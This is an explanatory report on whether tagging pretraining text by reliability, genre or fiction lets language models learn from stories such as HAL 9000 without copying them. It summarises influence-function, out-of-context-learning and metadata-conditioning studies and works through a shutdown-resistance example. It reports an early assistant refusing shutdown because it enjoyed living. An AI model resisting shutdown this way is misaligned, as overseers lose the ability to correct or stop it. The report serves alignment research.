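# Tagging training data by reliability, genre and fiction: can a model learn from a text without adopting it?

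## Why train on text the model should not imitate

A language model learns to predict nearly any kind of text, including encyclopedias, court records, programming forums, novels, conspiracy sites and abuse. Developers want the knowledge and fluency that come from this breadth, but without a model that imitates its worst sources or treats everything it was trained on as true. One proposal is to tag each document with a string or special token that indicates something about it, such as its source, genre or reliability. The hope is that the model will then learn what the text contains without imitating it or accepting its claims as fact.

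In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, faces disconnection and kills all but one of the crew. A model in training processes this book along with many other stories and essays about machines that turn on their makers. Later, its developer begins every conversation with a sentence telling the model that it is an AI assistant. By then, the novel is part of the model's evidence about how an AI talks and what it does when someone tries to turn it off.

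### From predicting text to acting on it

Training software cuts each document into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives a probability to every possible next token in light of the ones before it. Training then lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token in position $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Each step shifts the weights a little, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The formula has no term for whether the developer approves of the text. A good guess at HAL's next line lowers the loss just as a good guess at the boiling point of ethanol does.

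Developers train models in stages. The main stage, pretraining, uses general text. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text. Post-training produces the assistant. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides post-training into a part that reinforces answers in line with the developer's values and a part in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, will continue a prompt in whatever voice the prompt suggests, including that of a fictional AI such as HAL.

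A novel in the training data can matter even when the prompt doesn't bring it up. When a model uses a statement from its training that is absent from the prompt, this is called out-of-context learning. To test for it, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, wrote descriptions of seven invented chatbots, each with its own habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its calling code. They finetuned the largest GPT-3 base model (175 billion parameters) on the descriptions, with no examples of Pangolin speaking German. Then they gave the model a prompt that named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English, and they counted a reply in German as a pass.

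After finetuning on 300 copies of each description, the model scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% for the untouched model, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, accuracy rose to a modest 17%, which means the model at least sometimes behaved as a description said. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best average there was 9%, although with one choice of prompt GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions. Larger models did better in both of the model families that the team tested.

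All of these results came from finetuning old models on a small artificial dataset. The paraphrase result still seems the relevant one for pretraining, since real text repeats an idea, such as the rebellious computer, in many wordings and seldom in identical copies.

Another of their experiments is closer to the worry about HAL. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model went through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each reply and training strengthens whatever scores well. The program gave a small reward for cheerful film reviews and about ten times as much for replies in German. The only hint of German in the prompt was the name Pangolin. A model that had earlier trained on the Pangolin descriptions learned to reply in German, and did so 88% of the time after 500 steps. A control model trained on the same material without those descriptions never learned to. So a late training stage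 can strengthen what a model learned from earlier text, rather than overwrite it, if the reward happens to favor it.

### The hypothesis, and a passage about HAL

Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, made a claim about safety out of this possibility, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Self-fulfilling misalignment, in his sense, is a model misbehaving in ways that its training text said AI systems would. Train a powerful model to predict a blog post on how powerful models will probably have bad goals, and you make it likelier to have bad goals. People often hear this as a worry that the model will find out about deception. It isn't. Turner takes for granted that a capable model will know what deception is, and his concern is which tendencies the training strengthens. (Tice and colleagues have since tested the idea by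 controlled pretraining, and a later section gives their results.)

Evidence that predates the post comes from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which looked for the training passages that influenced particular answers. In one case, a user told an early version of an assistant at the AI company Anthropic that the experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, adding that it enjoyed living and learning.

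An influence function estimates how much a given answer would change if one more copy of a given passage went into the training set. For a passage $z$ and some measured quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of the answer, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the passage, which gives the direction training on it would change the weights. $H$ describes how the overall loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse corrects the change for that curvature. The first factor measures whether the corrected change makes the answer more or less likely. Nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it.

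In an 810-million-parameter model, the highest-scoring passages only shared words with the answer. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene with HAL from Clarke's sequel, *2010*. HAL kills nobody in the scene. As the ship counts down to ignition, a crew member keeps his hand near a cutoff switch and thinks that HAL is lonely, and HAL says it is sorry the humans cannot stay. Much of the rest of the list was science fiction about lifelike machines. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant was probably imitating at a fairly abstract level, not planning for its own survival.

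This is weak evidence that the novel caused the answer. The assistant had been finetuned, but the calculation covered only pretrained models, only some of their layers and only a fraction of the pretraining text. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged these limits, and also noted that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the results of actually retraining on altered data. The second passage on the 52-billion-parameter model's list doesn't involve AI. It describes a man dying of thirst in a desert, watching a snake. If that passage contributed to the answer, deleting every robot story would still leave plenty of text from which a model could pick up a wish to go on existing.

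Later tests of the method are not encouraging either. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the questions that only the full model got right, where the removed sentences had evidently mattered, and checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant. But for facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact (such as Paris and France), and at most 26% did when the corpus was Wikipedia. Many of the others mentioned only one half. An attitude towards shutdown is surely more diffuse than a fact such as the capital of France, so there is little reason to think the HAL result is more reliable.

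*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly across several tasks and suggests that earlier successes owed more to the choice of case studies than to accurate calculation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single kind of attribution may give an incomplete view, and that someone in bad faith could pick whichever kind suits their claim. Attribution scores can also be tested by removing the documents they identify as responsible for a behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a team tried this with finetuning documents, using several scoring methods, and often did worse than by removing documents at random. The test used finetuning data rather than novels in pretraining, but the HAL finding was never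 checked in a similar way. The HAL passage illustrates Turner's hypothesis well but is only weak evidence for it.

Turner himself told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". The AI Futures Project goes further and argues that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's alignment, far behind both parts of post-training. Its example is Anthropic's Claude 4, which mostly behaves as its developer trained it to, even though its pretraining data presumably included the usual stories about robots. This is a fair point about ordinary conversations, but it is weaker for unusual situations that post-training did not cover, where a model might fall back on what it learned from those stories.

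### Reasons to keep the text

If there is even some chance that the stories do harm, the obvious response is to leave them out. This has real costs.

One reason to include such text is the knowledge it contains. A model that helps with safety research, or watches another model for signs of deception, needs knowledge of what deception by an AI could look like. Commenters on Turner's post argued that anyone who hopes to use one AI system to align a stronger one will want the helper to understand how alignment fails. Thorough filtering does remove knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI removed material related to biological weapons from pretraining data and later finetuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers on that subject. The models improved but stayed noticeably behind unfiltered ones on a test of such knowledge. Developers want that lasting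 ignorance about weapons, but ignorance of the literature on AI risk would be a handicap, and hard to repair afterwards.

People also use these systems to write and discuss fiction. An assistant trained on text without convincing villains would be little help in writing a thriller, and it would give a nonsensical answer to a student who asked why HAL turned on the crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

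Less obviously, novels seem to contribute to a model's general language ability. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT, a small older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. One was trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on one and a half billion words of Wikipedia and half a billion words of novels, mostly popular fiction. On novels that neither had been trained on, the Wikipedia version correctly predicted 54% of hidden words and the mixed version 66%, as expected. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the Wikipedia version was slightly ahead, at 65% against 63%, which is also unsurprising because it had trained on a third more Wikipedia text.

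Even on Wikipedia articles, the model trained partly on novels did consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Many were pronouns such as *you*, *she* and *them*. Others were words of dialogue and possibility (*say*, *asks*, *could*, *would*) or of thought and wanting (*know*, *want*). It did worse on first names. Roland and So think fiction helps a model keep track of who is who across a passage and handle people who reason by talking to each other.

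They also ranked passages from unseen novels by how much training on fiction had helped to predict them. Every passage near the top had several characters, and nearly all were turning points in a story, involving conflict or its release. If the gain from fiction comes from scenes where people's desires conflict, a filter that removes bad conduct risks removing what makes the novels useful. BERT is very different from a modern assistant, so the percentages should not be relied on, but the findings may still be relevant because an assistant works in dialogue with someone it calls *you*.

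### The tagging proposal and its two promises

Turner did not ask anyone to stop writing about dangerous AI. He added a notice to his post saying that the place to intervene is the training and not the human conversation, and TurnTrout's list of remedies accordingly contains only things that a developer can do:

- Filtering removes the documents that depict or predict misconduct by AI systems before training begins.
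- Adding positive text increases the share of documents in which AI systems behave well.
- Tagging keeps the troubling documents but marks them, so that the model ties the conduct in them to the mark.
- Gradient routing steers what the model learns from chosen documents into a chosen part of its weights, which the developer can later switch off.

A developer can combine these approaches. Tagging is particularly attractive because it keeps every document in the training data and lets the whole network learn from it, so in principle nothing is lost.

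Under the proposal, a person or a classifier gives each document or passage a tag $t$ before training. Training then goes on as usual, except that the model predicts each token from the tag as well as the earlier text, so that it learns $p_\theta(x_i \mid t, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. This method is called metadata conditioning. Conditional training is the version that marks passages simply as good or bad and generates after the good mark. After training, the developer either puts a favourable tag in front of every prompt or uses no tag. The model's default behaviour is what it says or does when the prompt carries no tag. The proposal succeeds if this default behaviour resembles that of a model that never trained on the troubling text, and if the model can still tell you about as much about that text, when asked, as one that trained on all of it without tags.

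Saying that the model should not "resemble" a text can mean that it should not act on the text or that it should not take the text to be true. With HAL, the concern is the model's conduct, since a model that thinks the voyage really happened would not worry developers. Belief is the concern with a site claiming that the moon landings were a hoax, and the model should be able to report that claim without asserting it.

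Some documents fit neither pattern. When Grosse and colleagues studied two other answers, in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, the most influential passages for the large model were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. These articles are non-fiction, and many are careful and sincere, so they might well be tagged as highly reliable. Yet they describe conduct that no developer wants a model to copy. They need a different kind of tag, for instance one marking the passage as a description of how an AI should not behave.

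There is also some reason to expect that a tag could fulfil one of the two promises without the other, because knowing and acting were separate achievements in the chatbot experiments. Even the smallest models learned to recall what Pangolin does, but only the larger ones made much progress in doing it. A researcher can test belief by asking the model questions without a tag, but testing conduct requires putting the model in a situation, also without a tag, and watching what it does. A model could correctly explain that HAL is a character in a novel and still answer much as HAL would when asked to consent to a shutdown.

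## What a tag changes in what the model learns

Suppose a developer tags every scene with HAL as fiction and every engineering log as a record. The model learns how each kind of passage continues, but this training doesn't determine which kind it will follow when a prompt has no tag, such as when a user tells it that it will be switched off tonight. The developer has to address that separately, and some of the obvious methods defeat the purpose of the tags.

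### The loss with a tag

Call the training loss given earlier $L_{\text{plain}}$, and write $x_{<i}$ for all the tokens before position $i$. With a tag $m$ in front of the passage, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{tag}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid m, x_{<i}).$$

The sum covers only the tokens of the passage, so the model uses the tag as input but isn't trained to predict it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, excluded the tag's tokens because training on them had slightly hurt their models in preliminary runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, instead describes a loss that at first includes the tag's tokens and later leaves them out. Including them adds a term $-\log p_\theta(m)$, which teaches the model how common each tag is.

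Over a whole corpus, tagged and untagged text are related by

$$p(x) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(x \mid m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the share of passages with tag $m$. Training without tags fits the model to the blend on the left. Training with tags fits it to the separate distributions $p(x \mid m)$ on the right. The model stores all of them in the same weights, but it can give very different continuations depending on the tag.

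A model trained only on tagged text won't necessarily produce the blend when the tag is missing. The identity describes the corpus, and the model has never had to add the parts together in training. The loss also doesn't depend on what the tag means in English. The word "record" matters only through the passages that follow it. Gao and colleagues got the same benefit when they scrambled web addresses into random strings, a test covered in the next section.

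### Eighty stories and twenty records

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A corpus contains many passages in which someone is about to shut down an AI. Of these, 80% are fiction, and the AI resists in 90% of them. The other 20% are factual records, such as logs and incident reports, and the AI resists in 10% of those. Across all the passages, the rate of resistance is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

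A model that has learned the untagged passages well will therefore resist 74% of the time when a prompt gives no hint of its genre. If the developer tags the passages correctly, the model resists 10% of the time after a "record" tag and 90% after a "fiction" tag, so it can still write the rebellious computer on request.

The untagged model in effect picks a genre at random and then mostly sticks to it, so the 74% doesn't describe one moderately stubborn character. If the first line of the continuation shows resistance, the passage is fiction with probability $0.72/0.74$, or 97%, and the model should continue as a novel would. If the first line shows compliance, the passage is a record with probability $0.18/0.26$, or 69%.

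How much does the model gain by using the tag? Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula for this. They train models on automatically extracted descriptions of the upcoming text, which work like a very large set of tags. Write $C$ for the earlier text, $Y$ for the continuation and $F$ for the tag or description. The lowest loss that any model can reach is the entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ without $F$ and $H(Y \mid C, F)$ with it. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. The difference between the two,

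$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

is the information that the tag adds to what the earlier text already gives away.

In the shutdown example, when there is no earlier text, the tag reduces the uncertainty about whether the AI resists from 0.83 bits to 0.47, a difference of 0.36 bits. If the passage has already mentioned a starship and its brooding computer, the tag adds almost nothing, so training does little to make the model rely on it. This could be a problem for tagging novels, since most are recognisable within a few lines. Castillo and colleagues splice pieces of different documents together during training so that the earlier text is a worse guide and the model has to use the descriptions.

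### A few wrong tags

No classifier tags a corpus perfectly. Suppose it wrongly tags 10% of the fiction as records and makes no other mistakes. Those passages are 8% of the total, and they join the 20% that really are records. The rate of resistance after a "record" tag is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.08 \times 0.9}{0.2 + 0.08} = \frac{0.092}{0.28} \approx 0.33.$$

A classifier that tags about 92% of the passages correctly more than triples the rate of resistance after the record tag. This happens because fiction outnumbers records four to one, so the small share of fiction that is mistagged makes up 29% of everything tagged as a record. If 80% of the passages were records instead, the same error rate would raise resistance only from 10% to 12%.

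The opposite mistake, tagging records as fiction, is nearly harmless. If the classifier does this to a tenth of the records, the rate of resistance after a "record" tag stays at 10%, and the rate after a "fiction" tag falls slightly, to 88%. A developer with this corpus should therefore withhold the "record" tag in doubtful cases. To keep resistance after that tag below 15%, the classifier could mistakenly tag no more than about 1.7% of the fiction as records.

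### What a prompt gives away without a tag

Real prompts nearly always contain some hint of genre, so the default is not a single number. When the tag is missing, a good model has to weigh the possible tags by how well each fits the text so far:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_m p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, m)\; p(m \mid x_{<i}).$$

Castillo and colleagues illustrate this with a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text. A few Reddit-style sentences in the prompt raise the probability that the source is Reddit, and the model then continues in that style. Whoever writes the prompt therefore controls the guess about the source. With a tag in the prompt, the model doesn't need to guess, and the factor $p(m \mid x_{<i})$ drops out of the formula.

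In the shutdown corpus, the odds of a record against fiction start at one to four, and the rate of resistance is 74% for a prompt that fits both genres equally well. Suppose the prompt contains a ticket number and a timestamp, and such wording is sixteen times as common in records as in fiction. The odds become four to one in favour of a record, and the rate of resistance falls to 26%. A prompt that reads like a story raises the rate, which is the basis of an objection discussed later.

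### Setting the default

A developer can put the good tag in front of every prompt, drop tags at random during training, or end pretraining with an untagged stretch, called a cooldown. The table gives the results for the shutdown example, assuming correct tags, a prompt with no hint of genre and a model that learns its training text perfectly. These figures come from reasoning, and nobody has measured them.

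| Method | Text the model trains on without tags | Resistance with no tag | Resistance after "record" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tag on every prompt | None | Not set by training | 10% |
| Tags dropped at random | A random sample of all passages | 74% | 10% |
| Cooldown on the same mixture | A random sample of all passages, at the end | 74% | 10%, if the model retains it |
| Cooldown on records only | Records, at the end | 10% | 10% |

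The most direct way to use the separation is to put the good tag on every prompt. Some evidence suggests that a suitable tag helps, although it concerns general ability and not conduct. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with one of three kinds of tag: a web address, a score for educational quality, or a topic and format. They tested each model with and without a tag that suited the questions. The average score over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 47.8 to 48.3 with a web address, from 46.6 to 47.0 with the top quality score, and from 46.7 to 47.5 with a topic and format. Gao and colleagues got a similar gain, from 56.7 to 57.2, by prepending invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com, so the exact tag need not have appeared in training.

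The effect of a tag can also be exaggerated. A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Fan and colleagues ran their model with and without the tag and combined the two sets of logits:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{no tag}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{tag}} - \ell_{\text{no tag}}).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary effect of the tag, and a larger value exaggerates it. If the choice between resisting and complying depended on a single token, $\gamma = 1.5$ would cut resistance after the "record" tag from 10% to about 2%. With the wrong tags described above, resistance would fall from 33% to about 17%, so exaggeration could make up for part of the classifier's error. But exaggeration can also make the model write false things. With a tag for a fashion blog and $\gamma = 4$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed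 him for wearing too much jewelry.

The weakness of this method is that somebody will eventually leave the tag out, for instance by running a copy of the weights without the developer's software. A model trained only on tagged text then gets input unlike any it saw in training. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with a web address in front of every document and tested it without one. It averaged 50.3 over ten tests, against 55.7 for a model trained without tags, and on one set of difficult science questions it scored 28.8 against 42.7. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how the model's conduct would change, but a developer would hardly want to rely on how such a model behaves without a tag.

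Dropping tags at random avoids that problem. If a share $d$ of the passages has no tag, the average loss is

$$L = (1-d)\,L_{\text{tag}} + d\,L_{\text{plain}},$$

and the second term trains the model on exactly the blend that the corpus contains. The model works without a tag, but in the shutdown example its default is 74%, the same as if the developer had never bothered with tags. Fan and colleagues left the tag empty for 10% of their corpus throughout training, for the practical reason that any intermediate version of the model could then be used untagged.

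A developer could also drop tags selectively, removing them from records and keeping them on every piece of fiction, which amounts to tagging only the troubling text. The default then falls to 10%, because a missing tag now indicates a record. This is probably the cheapest version of the proposal, but it makes the default depend on how much fiction the classifier misses. If it misses 10%, those stories go into training untagged and, by the earlier arithmetic about errors, the default is 33%.

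### The cooldown problem

A cooldown is the best known way to make a model trained with tags usable without them. Gao and colleagues' method, Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), puts the website's domain name in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then uses no tags for the last 10%, the cooldown. The cooldown uses different documents from the same corpus, so the model doesn't train on any document twice. The 1.6-billion-parameter model worked well without a tag, averaging 56.7, compared with 56.4 for a model that had 10% untagged text mixed in throughout and 55.7 for one trained without any tags.

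The differences are small, and each result comes from one full training run. Gao and colleagues estimated the random variation at about 0.1 points by repeating only the last tenth of a standard run, which probably understates it. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain using a different corpus and different test software. Their version of MeCo scored 46.7 on prompts with five worked examples, the same as ordinary training.

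For the proposal in this report's title question, whether MeCo speeds up learning matters less than what its last stage teaches. 

In the shutdown example, the data for a cooldown on the same corpus is again 80% fiction, and the loss is lowest when the model resists shutdown 74% of the time. The better such a cooldown works, the more closely it restores the default that the tags were meant to avoid.

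The cooldown doesn't seem to erase the separation, however. After it, Gao and colleagues gave their model questions with a real web address in front and no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 with the address of a trivia site, 53.6 with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7 with no address. On the three other tests in this comparison, the score without an address also fell between the other two. This is roughly what you would expect if the cooldown had taught the model a blend while the tags kept their effect, but the scores measure correct answers and give little evidence about conduct.

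A cooldown on selected text need not bring back the 74%. If a share $q$ of the cooldown passages is fiction, the untagged rate becomes

$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.$$

With records alone the figure is 10%, and to keep it at or below 20% the developer must limit fiction to an eighth of the shutdown passages. Text that mentions fiction can still count as "selected". An encyclopedia article on *2001* is a factual record about a novel, and it would help the model answer an untagged question about HAL without giving it practice at playing HAL.

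This is reasoning from the formulas, and no study found so far tests a selected cooldown after tagged training. The nearest evidence comes from a study without tags. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing the mix of documents about AI in the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models changes how they behave by default, which at least supports the idea that the choice of untagged text matters.

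But if selected text at the end of training can set the default, a developer could skip the tags, train on everything untagged, and then use the same cooldown. One possible reason to tag anyway is that an untagged model has learned resistance as the usual way for an AI to behave, and the cooldown has to overwrite that. A tagged model has learned to expect resistance after the "fiction" tag, so the cooldown might only have to establish what happens without it. The developer could also use the tag to call up the fiction on purpose. It's equally possible that both models end up with the same default, in which case the tags would have had no effect on untagged behavior.

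An experiment with four models could separate the effect of tagging from the effect of the cooldown. Two models would be pretrained on tagged text and two on untagged text. In each pair, one model would get a cooldown on the full mixture and the other on selected text. The researchers would then put all four in untagged shutdown situations and test their knowledge of the fiction. If the tagged model with the selected cooldown did no better than the untagged model with the same cooldown, there would be little reason to tag the data.

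Post-training is a further complication because it also trains the model on text the developer selected, and it comes last. Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training.

### Short prompts and the artificial grammars

All the figures so far apply only if a model trained with tags is still good at guessing the genre when the tag is missing. It may not be, because a model that usually gets the genre from a tag has less need to work it out from the text.

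Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with an artificial language where they knew every hidden property of every sentence. A sentence starts as a single symbol, and in each of five rounds a set of rules replaces every symbol with two or three new ones. Each round has two possible sets of rules, which gives $2^5 = 32$ grammars. The tag identifies the rules for the first round, the first three rounds or all five. They trained small 12-layer models on these sentences with the tag blanked out at random in half of them, so there was no cooldown. They trained other models without tags.

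The researchers then gave the models the start of a sentence, without a tag, and checked whether they could finish it grammatically under any combination of the rules. When the start was five symbols long, the models trained without tags succeeded 81% of the time, those trained with one-round tags 80%, those with three-round tags 7%, and those with full tags 0%. With ten symbols, the three-round models reached 88% and the full-tag models 74%, compared with 83% for the models trained without tags. With 25 or 50 symbols, all of the models scored between 82% and 88%.

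Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the hidden rules from the models' internal activations. For models with three-round or full tags and a five-symbol prompt, these classifiers did about as well as chance. With prompts of 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap to the untagged models had closed. They explain this with the same sum over tags as above. Tags make it easier to learn how a sentence continues under a known grammar, $p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, m)$, but the model gets worse at inferring the grammar from the text, $p(m \mid x_{<i})$. With a long prompt, inferring the grammar is easy enough for this not to matter.

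One measurement is hard to reconcile with the collapse to zero. The average loss on untagged text was the same for all the models, and at the position after five symbols it was 0.8867 for models trained without tags and 0.8866 for models trained with full tags. Models that predict the next symbol equally well should write grammatical sentences about equally often if they sample from their predictions. But the models may have always picked the most likely symbol, and then a slight error in ranking could make a whole sentence ungrammatical. The scores on one-symbol prompts fit that guess. The average for one-round tags was 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is exactly what five runs would give if one completed every prompt correctly and the other four completed none. The collapse to zero may therefore overstate the damage, but the classifiers' results, which don't depend on how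 the models generate text, also suggest damage.

So a model given an untagged shutdown prompt may miss a hint that it would otherwise have used. On the short prompt with the ticket number and timestamp, a model that reads the hint correctly resists shutdown 26% of the time, while one that misses it entirely stays at its starting rate of 74%. The weaker the model's inference, the more its behavior reflects the mix of its untagged training text, whatever the prompt looks like. This makes the choice of that text more important. If it was nearly all records, missing a hint does little harm, because the model's starting guess is already the one the developer wants.

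Tests on real text show a much milder effect. Fan and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter models without a tag or worked examples in the prompt. The average score was 46.7 for ordinary training, 46.9 for training with web addresses and 45.8 for training with quality scores. With five worked examples, which make the prompt much longer, the model trained with web addresses scored 47.8, compared with 46.7 for ordinary training, and the model trained with quality scores only matched ordinary training. The quality score is the closest of these tags to a mark of reliability, so its 0.9-point loss on short prompts is worth some attention, though it could be partly noise.

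A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), had more favourable results. The researchers again trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and left out the tag 10% of the time. They then gave the models real documents with an empty tag and trained classifiers on the internal activations to identify each document's topic, quality or author. The model trained without tags came last on all three. The classifiers worked from up to 100 tokens of text, which is far longer than many messages to an assistant. At that length the models in the grammar study had mostly recovered too, so the apparent contradiction with that study may not be real.

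Putting the tag after the document may help with short prompts. Fan and colleagues also put tags there and trained the model to predict them from the text, a skill that seemed to suffer in the grammar study. With detailed topic and format tags, this raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.3. But a tag at the end can't separate the genres, since the model has already had to predict the whole passage without it. In the shutdown example, the model's default would be 74%. A developer could perhaps put the tag before some passages and after others, though the passages with the tag after them would count as untagged text and would need to be selected as carefully as those in a cooldown.

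## How documents are tagged for reliability, genre and fiction

The shutdown example had only two kinds of text, fiction and records, and a classifier that could usually tell them apart. Real documents are harder to sort, partly because a word like "record" covers several properties that don't always occur together. A developer has to decide which property each tag describes, then find an affordable way to tag trillions of tokens.

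### Three properties that come apart

Reliability is how far a reader can trust a text's claims about the world. Genre is the kind of text it is, such as a news report, a novel or a forum thread, and shows mostly in form and style. Fictionality depends on whether the writer wants readers to believe the claims or only to imagine them. An encyclopedia article is usually nonfiction and reliable, as its genre suggests, but for many documents you can't infer one of these three properties from the others.

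| Document | Genre | Fiction? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wolf Hall*, Hilary Mantel's novel about Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell | Novel | Yes | Mostly, on the historical background |
| The New York *Sun*'s 1835 articles about winged people on the Moon | News report | No, the paper presented them as fact | No |
| *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project that follows an invented company | Story | The events are invented, but the prediction is sincere | Unknown when it came out |
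| The 1998 *Lancet* paper linking a vaccine to autism, which the journal retracted in 2010 | Research paper | No | No |
| A paper on AI safety with a page about an imagined system that escapes its servers | Research paper | Only that page | The argument can be checked, the scenario can't |

A single "trustworthy" tag would group *Wolf Hall* with the Moon articles, although a model should treat them differently. It can learn Tudor history from the novel as long as it doesn't take the dialogue for a transcript. It should learn from the Moon articles that newspapers sometimes print falsehoods, but it can't if the tag marks them as fiction.

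The wording of the *Lancet* paper didn't change when it was retracted, so a classifier given only the text can't detect the retraction. The developer would have to check each paper against a list of retractions, and do so again for the next model, because more papers will have been retracted by then.

### Using the web address

The easiest tag to obtain is the web address, which Gao and colleagues used. A web crawler stores it with each page, so the developer doesn't need to run a model to generate the tag.

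A page's web address nearly always identifies its source correctly, but it's a much poorer guide to reliability, genre and fiction, because one site can host many kinds of text. Wikipedia's article on *2001* recounts HAL's killings in its plot summary, in the same flat prose as the article on ethanol. The *Lancet*'s retracted papers appear under the same domain name as its sound ones. A blogging platform's domain name reveals almost nothing about any of the three properties.

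A developer could hire people to rate sites for reliability. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) found 18,500 domains with more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million smaller ones, in a 200-billion-token sample of the web. At five minutes a site, rating the larger domains would take about 1,500 hours, and rating the rest more than a million. But in the corpus that Gao and colleagues used, domains with more than about a thousand documents supplied only 42% of the text. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with documents from those domains tagged by site address and all other documents tagged "unknown". It averaged 56.4 on their ten tests, compared with 56.7 when every site had its own tag and 55.7 with no tags.

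### Tags that mean nothing

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing each address with a fixed random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0. Every page from Wikipedia still had the same tag, but the tag no longer contained the site's name. After a cooldown, this model had the same average score on untagged questions as the model trained with readable addresses. They concluded that the tags help by grouping documents and don't need to be meaningful.

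A tag's effect on the loss depends only on which text follows it, so a random string in front of every novel should separate novels from other text about as well as the word "fiction". A random string such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0 might even be the better choice, because it is unlikely to appear anywhere else, while people type "fiction" for many reasons.

But the test measured knowledge and reasoning, not conduct, and its prompts had no tag. When Gao and colleagues steered their models by putting a tag in front of the prompt, they used readable addresses. A meaningful tag has an advantage for steering, because a model can interpret one it has never seen. The invented address factquizmaster.com improved scores, presumably because of the words in it, and an unfamiliar random string couldn't have done that. A model can also learn about fiction from the rest of the corpus, including that its events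 didn't happen, and could apply this to a document tagged "fiction". With a random string, it would first have to work out what the documents tagged with it have in common. This difference matters more for belief than for conduct, and a later section looks at the evidence.

Web addresses also split a corpus into millions of groups, most of them tiny, whereas a fiction tag splits it into two. When Gao and colleagues kept only the ending of the address, such as "org", the average fell to 56.2, leaving about half the gain over training without tags. So a fiction tag probably won't make a model learn much faster, and the case for using one has to rest on separating fiction from other text.

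### Scoring each document

A developer can have a model read the page instead of relying on its address alone. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which uses a page's address and text to assign it one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They drafted the categories by hand, asked a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to sort sample pages, and revised the categories where its answers were shaky. They then trained 140-million-parameter classifiers to imitate it, first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. These classifiers sorted the full collection of 200 billion tokens.

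The formats are the closest equivalent to genre. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reprints the full list of 24, which includes Creative Writing, News Article, Nonfiction Writing and Academic Writing. None of them indicates whether a text is true, so a perfect classifier would correctly label the *Sun*'s Moon articles as news and the retracted vaccine paper as academic writing.

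Separating format from topic is useful for tagging fiction, since *2001* and a critic's essay about it share the topic of literature but not a format. Wettig and colleagues measured how much the two labels overlap with the normalised mutual information,

$$\frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)},$$

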